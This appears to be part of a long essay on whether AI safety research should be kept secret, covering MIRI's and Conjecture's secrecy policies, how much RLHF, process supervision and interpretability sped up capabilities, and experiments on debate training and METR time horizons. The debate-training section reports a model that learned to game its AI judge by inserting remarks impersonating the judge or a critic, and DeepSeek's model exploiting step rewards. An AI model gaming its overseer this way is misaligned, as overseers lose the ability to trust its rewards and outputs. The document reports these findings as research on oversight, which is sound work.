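Soares also valued secrecy because MIRI could later decide what to release and to whom, but could never take back a publication. He pointed out, though, that waiting leaves other people less time to build on the result, and that someone may waste effort discovering it again. Keeping the option to publish is also of little use if nobody returns to the decision. One reviewer of AI safety organisations knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI had never released it and might have forgotten about it.

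### Conjecture's rules for secret projects

MIRI described its aims but said little about its daily procedure. Conjecture published its internal rules, except for the details of its information security. It published them partly so that outsiders could hold it to them, and partly so that other organisations could adopt similar rules and share secrets more easily.

The rules covered information that could speed up progress towards AGI, such as code or a theory that would make neural networks train faster. They also covered Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a published technique, because revealing this could draw attention to the technique. They did not cover information that would merely embarrass the company.

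Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation | Every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
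| Public | Anyone | Already public, and Conjecture assumes that it can't take the information back |

The coordinator, initially Connor, had access to every secret and private project. When a project began, the coordinator and the project leader discussed what it covered, what people had already written about it, who knew about it and who should know, and then chose its level of secrecy. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator had to agree unless he could give a good reason to refuse. Any technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret.

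Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people or groups who knew about it and any details they could discuss more freely. To add someone to a secret project, a member spoke to the project leader before giving all the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settled disagreements and could veto a newcomer even if the whole team agreed. Where possible, staff were supposed to share sensitive information by talking rather than writing. Conjecture asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including a senior leader, would lose their job. It promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

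Conjecture classified whole projects and collections of code because it thought people could keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would keep some harmless findings secret. For example, a researcher on a secret project who found a useful way to detect deception would need the others' agreement to release it separately.

Conjecture's policy was narrower than MIRI's in that it made only possible capability advances secret by default, but it was stricter inside the organisation. MIRI wanted to let colleagues talk to each other before anyone had checked whether an idea was dangerous. Conjecture limited what its staff shared with each other and told them to ask whether a colleague needed to know, so researchers could have the freedom Soares hoped for only within a project. Conjecture recognised this drawback, writing that 99% of ideas "are not solutions, they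 are brain food", whose whole value lies in sharing them.

Conjecture also worried about how secrecy would affect its staff, many of whom were young immigrants whose social lives revolved around their colleagues. They would no longer be able to talk about much of their work, and Conjecture thought that people who felt stressed or isolated were more likely to break secrecy. It considered giving each person some non-secret work, or adding a trusted friend to a project but telling them only its general outline, but it didn't promise to do either.

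### How quickly a secret becomes hard to keep

Conjecture justified the divisions between colleagues with a short calculation. If each person keeps every secret with probability p, independently of the others, then all n people keep them with probability pⁿ. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people, and the table also shows two smaller groups.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 6 do | All 10 do | All 30 do |
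|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 4% |

If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, limiting it to six people instead of 30 raises the chance that everyone keeps it from 21% to 74%. If a team of five and the coordinator consult four outsiders about releasing a result, ten people know, and the chance falls from 74% to 60%. A leak matters only if they decide against release, but those are the cases in which the result is most likely to be dangerous.

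The percentages are illustrative, and people's chances of leaking may not be independent. Colleagues who share careless habits tend to leak together, so for the same average reliability, the chance that nobody leaks would be higher than the table shows. A leak may also do no harm if it never reaches anyone who would use it.

However, the calculation leaves out how long the secret must be kept. Suppose each person has a 99% chance of keeping it in any given year. After ten years, the chance that all 30 have kept it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For six people it is 55%. An organisation that plans to keep something secret indefinitely needs a much smaller group, or much more reliable people, than one that only needs a few months' delay.

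### Judging work that outsiders can't read

Donors to a secretive research organisation can't easily tell whether it is doing anything useful. The reviewer who knew about the 2010 result compared AI safety organisations every year to help donors choose between them. MIRI's policy made this difficult, since an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or wanted to hide something discreditable. MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, but intelligent people have spent years in isolation on pointless work.

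The reviewer had given money to MIRI for many years and stopped in 2018, mainly because of its lack of disclosure and partly because of its large budget and reserves. But the reviewer also thought that donors who fund only what they can read give researchers a financial reason to publish things that ought to stay secret.

One possible solution was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones. That gives donors more information than the organisation's own assurances, but everyone else has to trust the large donors' judgment. Each reader is also another person who might leak the work. Another possible solution was to rely on staff to expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous results. Staff might well report fraud, but they are less likely to notice that their whole approach is mistaken.

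A researcher funded by MIRI suggested a simpler approach, in which donors would judge an organisation by its public output and treat its private work like administrative overhead. Overhead uses money without producing a visible benefit, but it doesn't make an organisation bad. This approach is fair to donors but undervalues secretive organisations. If MIRI published a fifth of its work and all of its work was equally valuable, donors using this approach would think MIRI was a fifth as productive as it really was. The researcher published most of their own work and usually dropped ideas that seemed likely to increase risk, much as Nanda and Casper advised for interpretability.

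MIRI continued to attract funding despite its secrecy, though it might have raised even more if it had published more. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $7,703,750 for MIRI's general support. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Together with part of an earlier grant, this provided $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) estimated was roughly 60% of its predicted budget. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

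MIRI's earlier openness may have helped it get funding. Two commenters recalled that Open Philanthropy thought poorly of MIRI's research until the logical induction paper came out, then gave MIRI a substantial grant. An organisation that had been secretive from the start would have had no such paper to show. For this reason, one of the commenters wanted MIRI to keep publishing a few clear results.

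The critics also worried that secrecy would keep people outside MIRI from joining the field or improving its work. The reviewer feared that if MIRI hid its best research, the whole field would look unproductive and attract fewer newcomers. The commenter who wanted more clear results replied that openness hadn't brought much scrutiny either. Most of academia and industry had shown no interest, and only a few outside researchers had engaged closely with MIRI's work. MIRI had once prepared many formal papers in case a conference created interest in its field, but hardly anyone read them. The commenter still thought secrecy was bad for public discussion and recruitment.

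MIRI's small readership weakens the argument that it lost a great deal of feedback by keeping results private. The feedback it lost could still have been valuable, because one good critic can save a team years of work. The argument from small readership also applies less well to research that many people can check and use, such as experiments on widely available models.

Others found the case for secrecy more persuasive. One reader of MIRI's announcement, who had been thinking about how much people achieve by focusing on a few things, concluded that the policy was "quite sensible".

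In practice, the policy could also be more flexible than its name implied. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger reported that he and the institute had agreed to make his research agenda an exception. Soares commented that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. He said the policy was there for researchers who felt uneasy about releasing something.

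This exception answers the complaint that MIRI would hide plainly harmless work, but it relies on researchers recognising such work. Soares warned in the same comment that the rewards for publishing in machine learning are so strong that many people would call a result obviously safe without good evidence. He wanted researchers to feel comfortable deciding not to publish. The exception is easiest to apply to work like Hubinger's, which wasn't part of the secret programme, and much harder to apply to deep conceptual work if Soares was right that nobody can predict where that leads.

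### The failure of MIRI's main private programme

MIRI's private programme never produced a finished theory to release or withhold. In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares said that the project to find new foundations for AI had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He thought part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly to be ready in time. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for new approaches.

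The failure is weak evidence against secrecy because the project was unlikely to succeed under any policy. Suppose it would have had a 10% chance of success if MIRI had worked openly. If secrecy halved that chance, the probability of failure was 95%, and if secrecy doubled it, the probability was 80%. If these two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the failure raises the probability that secrecy halved the chance of success from 50% to only 54%. The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any project that was likely to fail either way.

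In 2020, MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the approaches in other researchers' open work, and they later concluded that the whole field had moved too slowly. MIRI continued some public research of its own that year, including work on Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings. That work can't serve as a comparison for the private research, because MIRI had chosen different projects to make public and warned that they were unrepresentative of its research.

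The outcome also doesn't show whether secrecy prevented any harm, because Soares is unsure why the research failed. If the theory was wrong, it might have contained nothing useful to capabilities researchers. If the theory was right but MIRI carried out the work badly, a better-funded laboratory might have succeeded with the same ideas.

Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful to others. MIRI told the public what it had been aiming for and that it had lost hope, but its 2020 update gave no technical account of what it had tried. Another group with the same idea couldn't learn from the update which attempts to avoid. Publishing the reasons for the failure might have saved others years of work if the theory was at fault, or let an outsider find the mistake if the execution was.

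The yearly updates still had some value. The commenter who wanted more clear results had worried that MIRI would stay silent for five years and then reveal that it had long thought its research was doomed. But MIRI admitted disappointment after two years and failure after three. An organisation can therefore report honestly on its progress without revealing its methods, although outsiders have to take its word for both good and bad news.

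### What followed

Conjecture published its rules as a trial, intending to review them every quarter and revise them after some months of experience. The rules show how Conjecture planned to handle dangerous results, but not how well the plan worked or what Conjecture does today.

MIRI has largely moved away from the research that prompted its policy. In 2023 it decided to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) by its chief executive, Malo. It also began to explain its views to a wide audience, and it expected both efforts to take priority over research. It made the change because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. According to the *Research* page on its website, MIRI still does some alignment research, but this is now "a fairly small part" of its activities.

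MIRI's current work would achieve little if it were kept private, since governments can't act on proposals they haven't seen. In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach. By contrast, MIRI (2025) listed a book, the campaign to promote it, and the work of its technical governance team among the things donors had recently paid for. That team publishes openly. In September 2026 alone, its *MIRI TGT Blog* explained how to verify other parties' use of computing power and offered reading lists and advice for people who want to enter the field.

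## How much safety research has sped up capabilities, and whether anyone could tell in advance

MIRI kept its results private partly because it thought nobody could reliably tell a harmless insight from a dangerous one. Christiano accepted some capability gains because he thought safety research causes very little acceleration. The choice of policy depends heavily on whether these claims are true, and there is now some evidence on both.

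### A rough estimate of the speed-up

In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether they advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers in a crowded field get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. He expected safety researchers to add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress. He called this a rough argument and told people to look at the facts of each case.

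His 3% figure implies a formula. If the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power α, then 1.1^α = 1.03, and α is about 0.31. Suppose there are nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and each safety researcher advances capabilities B times as much as a capabilities researcher does. The speed-up is then:

(1 + B/9)^0.31 − 1

B is the same quantity as in Christiano's estimate of the cost of externalities, where the proposed values ran from 10% to 1,000%.

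| B | Speed-up | Time saved if powerful AI was ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 12 days |
| 30% | 1.0% | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 3.3% | 4 months |
| 1,000% | 26% | 2 years |

Christiano's "less than 1%" therefore holds as long as B is below about 30%. Crowding matters less than B does. Even with no crowding (α = 1), a B of 10% gives a speed-up of only 1.1%.

A single very useful discovery could raise the average a lot. One person in the thread thought that some of the most valuable ideas come from people worried about safety, because they are unusually good at picturing what AGI would look like. The example given was Christiano's work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas mostly don't matter, and that the field keeps overrating them compared with spending money on bigger models.

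The formula also leaves out money. A finding that helps researchers very little could still make a product popular and bring in new investors.

Christiano thought that people who care about safety had sped up AI, almost entirely through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. But they chose to train it expecting a big capability advance, so we can't use that speedup to estimate how large the side effects of safety research are.

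### Human feedback, InstructGPT and ChatGPT

RLHF is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more useful. Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He expected that the simplest workable approaches to alignment would train a model on people's evaluations of its actions, and he wanted a basic version running so that researchers could study how it fails. His colleagues finished a first project with language models in 2019, and a later team turned the method into a product.

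That product was InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers people had written. It then asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers the reward model scored highly. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

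ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way to InstructGPT, came out in November 2022. Hendrycks blamed the InstructGPT work for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which he said pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) gives a much smaller estimate. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered to their business. He also argued that holding the method back would leave people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up more abruptly.

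Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra AI investment and owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. On that basis, $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

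They still disagreed about how much the increase would speed up powerful AI. Christiano thought that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI and saw some chance that a race between Google and Microsoft would make a huge difference. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

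Much of the remaining dispute is about what OpenAI could have released without RLHF. People in the comments proposed two comparisons, and neither is clean:

- OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two.
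- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka thought it could not have been a viable product. He relied on a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that the training seemed poor even for that method, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not, and that users had attacked it through its web search.

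On this evidence, a popular chatbot would probably have appeared without the safety team's work, but later or with more embarrassing failures. Habryka was right that what ChatGPT's builders did is weak evidence of what others would have done, because the head of the team that Christiano thought had built it also cared about safety.

One commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. That is true, but it also applies to the harm from advancing capabilities sooner. A team that discounts the capability gain because others would soon have produced it must discount the safety gain for the same reason, unless others would have produced the two at different times.

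Christiano also blamed the rush of investment more on OpenAI's free public release of ChatGPT than on the research behind it. Anthropic held back its early assistant, which showed that a company could use RLHF without setting off such a rush.

### Process supervision and reasoning models

Under process supervision, people judge every step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision is based only on the final answer. Safety researchers were interested in process supervision because a model rewarded only for correct answers might reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of.

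In 2023 an OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and used them to train a reward model. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and the reward model chose one. The chosen solution was correct on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when the reward model had learned only from final answers. The team welcomed this as a safety method that improves performance. Under the strict rule, the improvement would count against the project, because reasoning is on the list of general capabilities.

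In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but didn't reveal whether it rewarded individual steps, so outsiders can't tell how much the earlier work contributed to o1.

The best evidence on what would have happened without process supervision came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model about as good as o1 at mathematics. DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning mainly for correct final answers. It had also tried reward models that score each step, but reported that these were unsuccessful because good steps were hard to define and check and the model could learn to exploit the reward. Process supervision was therefore not necessary for reasoning models. It may still have encouraged OpenAI to invest in them earlier, but in 2021 OpenAI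 researchers had already used final answers alone to train a model to pick out correct solutions, so the company had another route to them.

### Interpretability and H3

The H3 case is easier to judge because the researchers published their design, their reasons and their measurements. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. This takes a lot of computation on long texts. State space models instead carry forward a fixed-size summary, which takes less computation, but in 2022 they were worse at language.

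In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason using two small tests based on Anthropic's research on induction heads. In the sequence ABCAB, an induction head should predict C, because C followed AB earlier. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, a small model needs two kinds of attention head to do this: an earlier one that passes on information about the previous token, and the induction head itself.

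On a version of this test where guessing scores 5%, attention scored 100% and two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular tokens and comparing them with later ones. They designed H3 to do both, and it scored 100%. Their blog post *H3* (2023) describes how they used what they had learned from such tests to build it.

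They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They also tested versions that kept two attention layers. In the table, GSS is the earlier model that scored 6.8%.

| Model | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

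Most of the improvement in the design that the H3 team scaled up came from combining H3 layers with attention layers. The insight from interpretability seems to have helped a great deal in models without attention, where H3's perplexity was 3.0 points better than GSS's. When each model had two attention layers, H3's advantage was only 0.2, and both beat an ordinary Transformer, which had a perplexity of 20.6. The team chose the version with attention when it built larger models. The team's faster training software came from separate work on hardware.

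The tests also had a longer history. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on the same weakness, traces research on this kind of recall back to 1969 and notes that other teams had tested neural networks on a very similar task since 2014. Someone trying to improve state space models could have found the weakness without knowing about induction heads.

H3 did lead to a more important successor, *Mamba* (2023), which could match good Transformers in the paper's own tests while generating text with less computation. One of the paper's benchmarks was an induction task. On another test, in which a model must copy only certain tokens, keeping H3's overall design but replacing an older inner layer with Mamba's new one raised the score from 57.0% to 99.7%. The new layer selects what to remember based on the input.

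In January 2023, Hendrycks said he couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. A researcher who had argued with Nanda that interpretability advances were extremely unlikely to improve the best models changed their mind after reading the Mamba paper. They called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has capability externalities, but still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, since studying models on toy tasks was not a new idea.

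By 2025, the technique had reached larger models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H family, which replaced most attention layers with Mamba layers to generate text faster. Interpretability tools were also helping researchers compare designs more directly. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) altered parts of each network's internal activity to find out which parts the network uses for recall. An engineer could use the same method to decide which design to develop.

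Some comparable findings came from research unrelated to safety. In 2023, researchers trying to process long texts efficiently discovered that models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss models include a related feature. Capabilities researchers study models' internals when it helps them, which makes it more likely that someone would have reached the insight behind H3 anyway.

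### The argument that researchers should stop publishing

A writer on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and related subjects, drew the most cautious conclusion from cases like these and asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, and to share them only privately with trusted alignment researchers. The writer argued that almost any such idea might be dangerous, because building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building one without regard to alignment, and far more people are attempting the latter. In the writer's view, even a tiny contribution in the wrong direction would be harmful, and a familiar idea could do more damage if it received more attention. In the comments, the writer made an exception for some theoretical work, such as research on what goals an AI should have.

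Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, wrote the best-known reply. He was sympathetic to caution but thought it was very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot. In his view, most published papers make no real progress, and even someone with a good idea struggles to convince others, who have their own projects. He argued that researchers have plenty of ideas but lack evidence of which ones are right. He also feared that people afraid to discuss capabilities would become afraid to think about them.

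Someone who agreed with him pointed to the history of deep learning. Some widely used techniques, such as the training algorithm Adam, arguably work for different reasons from those their inventors gave, while many brilliant ideas about Bayesian neural networks turned out to be useless. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, added that most of the work in capabilities research is running experiments to test ideas. He thought very few capability insights, if any, had come from alignment research, and asked the other side for examples. One person declined to give any because publicising them would be the mistake the post warned against.

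That refusal is reasonable, but the public examples may be a biased sample because people who know of a dangerous case have a reason to stay quiet. As Chan suggested, a trusted person could check private examples and report how many there are without describing them.

Gao's argument is strong for speculation but weaker for experiments. If capabilities researchers mainly lack knowledge of which ideas work, a forum post with a new idea gives them little, but a safety paper with careful tests may give them what they need. For example, many researchers thought training on human feedback (RLHF) was impractical until the early projects showed otherwise. Gao's supporter similarly advised people to reconsider publishing if they had found an inexpensive way to improve training and had checked that it worked.

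Another commenter noted that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. The side effects of ordinary safety research should be smaller still. If keeping all safety research private slowed it by half, that would set back safety far more than capabilities. The post's author could reply that safety researchers' ideas are unusually useful, but that amounts to claiming that B is well above 100%. None of the three cases supports a figure that high for the field as a whole.

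### How well experts predict research results

Almost nobody has tested whether researchers can predict if safety work will advance capabilities. The closest evidence is on a simpler task, predicting which of two ideas will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They removed the results and asked people and language models which method had done better on more benchmarks.

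The human test used 45 pairs from five topics in language processing. Wen and colleagues recruited five researchers for each topic, and 68% of the 25 had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 48.9% of pairs, no better than chance. The best researchers on each topic had a combined score of 60.0%, but the team picked them by their scores on the same test, so luck probably inflated the figure.

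A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and had access to older papers was right for 64.4% of the pairs. It scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

These results are imprecise. The researchers got 22 of 45 pairs right (48.9%), with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so they could be somewhat better than chance. The team also describes the 45 pairs as challenging, and its own system did worse on them than on the full set, so people might do better on typical pairs. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, which could plausibly happen by chance.

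Even so, these results don't suggest that experienced researchers can reliably tell from a description what will work. The study also found that mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the worse of two methods. The improvement from training on past results suggests that a forecaster can judge better with thousands of examples to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this, reporting that relatively small models can match or beat the best general ones after similar training. Its data cover only language processing, whereas Wen and colleagues also drew on papers in computer vision and robotics.

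Building such forecasters is also capability research. Wen and colleagues hope their system will speed up AI research by helping people, or AI agents, choose which ideas to try. A forecaster trained to spot safety projects that would greatly advance capabilities could serve the same purpose, since a company could search its output for ideas to copy.

### From experimental results to side effects

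Predicting whether a safety method will directly make a model better at other tasks means guessing the result of a test that nobody has run. The expert results suggest that researchers will often guess wrong, as does the earlier finding that verbal arguments were poor predictors of benchmark correlations. Once the team has a trained model, it can run the test instead of guessing.

Indirect effects are harder to predict. To foresee H3, Anthropic's researchers would have needed to know that another group would read their work, turn it into a test for state space models and design a better layer. Wen's experts, by contrast, knew the two methods and the benchmarks used to compare them.

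In other ways, side effects may be easier to predict. People can see that a model trained to please users might sell without knowing which of two RLHF methods works better. Habryka said that he had been arguing for about two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to commercial use. In January 2023, almost a year before Mamba, a commenter cited H3 as a sign that interpretability might inspire better designs. People can sometimes predict the direction of an effect, but its size is much harder to predict. Even after the fact, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's effect differed by a factor of about five.

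That disagreement also makes it hard to train better forecasters. Wen and colleagues could look up which method had performed better, but nobody has a list of safety papers with agreed estimates of how much each one advanced capabilities. Counting citations from capabilities papers would be a start, though the H3 paper shows that a citation can overstate how much a paper drew on the work it cites.

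Another problem is that a mediocre reviewer will flag more harmless projects than dangerous ones if large side effects are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 safety projects have large side effects, a number invented for illustration, and that a reviewer judges each project correctly 60% of the time, like the best experts in Wen's study. The reviewer would flag 12 of the 20 and also 392 harmless projects, so only 3% of flagged projects would be dangerous. At 80% accuracy, the reviewer would flag 16 dangerous projects and 196 harmless ones, so 7.5% of flagged projects would be dangerous.

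### What the evidence means for each policy

The right response to a flagged project depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Under the strict rule, a reviewer with 60% accuracy would cancel 392 harmless projects to stop 12 dangerous ones. A short delay or a private review would do much less harm to a project flagged by mistake, so checks that a team can reverse are better when reviewers can't reliably predict which projects are dangerous.

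| Policy | If large side effects are very rare | If they are common and people can spot them | If they are common and nobody can spot them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case weighing | Approves most projects, usually correctly | Rejects or changes the worst projects | Approves harmful projects by mistake |
| Measuring benchmarks against general capability | Still helps to judge the safety gain | Helps if the team also tests its method's effect on capability | Misses effects that come from other people's use of an idea |
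| Restricted publication | Needed for few results | Holds back the right results | Often holds back the wrong ones |
| Nondisclosure by default | Slows safety research for little benefit | Holds back more than necessary | Holds back harmful results that other policies would miss |

The three cases fit the first column best, with RLHF as the main exception. H3 and process supervision probably changed the timing of capability progress a little, and others had ways to reach similar results. A team weighing projects case by case could therefore start with a low estimate of the capability gain and raise it if the method makes products much more useful, which is how RLHF attracted money.

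Measuring capabilities before and after applying a method would have worked well for two of the three cases. InstructGPT's higher ratings and the extra mathematics problems solved with process supervision were visible before OpenAI published either method. Such a test would have missed the third case, the research on induction heads, because that work explained existing models without improving them.

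Restricted publication lets a team decide what to publish after it has these measurements. But in the RLHF case, restricting the paper would probably have mattered less than restricting the product, because competitors responded far more strongly to ChatGPT's popularity than to OpenAI's earlier publication of the InstructGPT method.

Nondisclosure by default depends least on foresight, but it is worthwhile only if safety research has large side effects on capabilities. Suppose it prevented every capability gain from safety research and slowed safety progress by half. If, as Christiano guesses, a month of faster capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the policy's benefits would equal its harms when safety research was speeding up capabilities by 5%. In the formula for the speed-up, that requires a B of about 150%, meaning that safety researchers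 advance capabilities one and a half times as much as full-time capabilities researchers. An organisation whose own research advances capabilities that much could have good reason for secrecy even if most of the field does not.

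## How each policy treats the experiments that decisions depend on

A company that wants one AI model to supervise the training of another needs to know whether the model being trained will fool the supervisor. A government deciding how to regulate AI agents needs to know how much work they can do alone. People can answer such questions only by experimenting on real systems, and those experiments may improve the systems or show others how to improve them. The policies conflict on which of these experiments to run and what to do with the results.

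### Training a model with a weaker judge

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics questions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Training went as follows:

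1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as a critic, writes a short argument against the solution.
3. A smaller model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If r is the share of votes in favour, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

In the comparison runs, which had no critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. With a real critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its best accuracy.

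| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on questions outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of an answer key.

The experiment helps a developer decide whether to keep training against an AI judge on tasks where nobody can look up the answer. It also revealed a practical risk, since the critic in early runs without a word limit won almost every time by writing at length. The team then limited it to 150 words.

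Two other studies suggest when debate is worth using. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The paper suggests auditing both conditions before using debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

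A team following the strict rule would probably have to reject debate training, because it improved mathematical reasoning by 2.1 points. That figure may also understate the externality. When an answer key exists, a capabilities team can get better results by training on it than by using debate. Debate matters most when there is no key, and Elasky and colleagues hope to use it for research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika list both research and planning as general capabilities, so debate would break the rule more clearly as it became better at overseeing this work.

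Case-by-case weighing would probably allow the project. Developers already train models with AI judges, and models that cheat the judge make worse products, so companies have their own reasons to look for a fix. A team should therefore attribute less of both the capability gain and the safety gain to its own work, but a safety team is more likely to check whether the fix also prevents deception.

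### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete without help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They based most of these times on more than 800 attempts by professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. They then ran leading models about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to each model's results:

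p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit gives β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were roughly a fifth as long, which would be 22 minutes for o3. If o3's success rate kept falling at that rate as tasks got longer, it would have about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued and applied to real work, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

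These measurements inform decisions about safeguards and regulation. Many developers have promised to choose safeguards according to what their models can do. In a comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR used the trend to argue that AI systems could handle month-long tasks within five years. It also warned that AI doing AI research could create a destabilising feedback loop.

The concern is that the graph may encourage the progress it measures. *measuring is not enough anymore*, written by someone who built one of METR's tasks and is now less proud of having done so, argues that the graph adds to the danger even if no company trains on the tasks or aims for a higher score. Its author suspects that companies do aim for one. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to a similar complaint that drawing attention to the measure was bound to create some hype. The employee still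 thought the project was strongly beneficial, because companies already aim for AI that improves itself and the public doesn't know such AI is possible.

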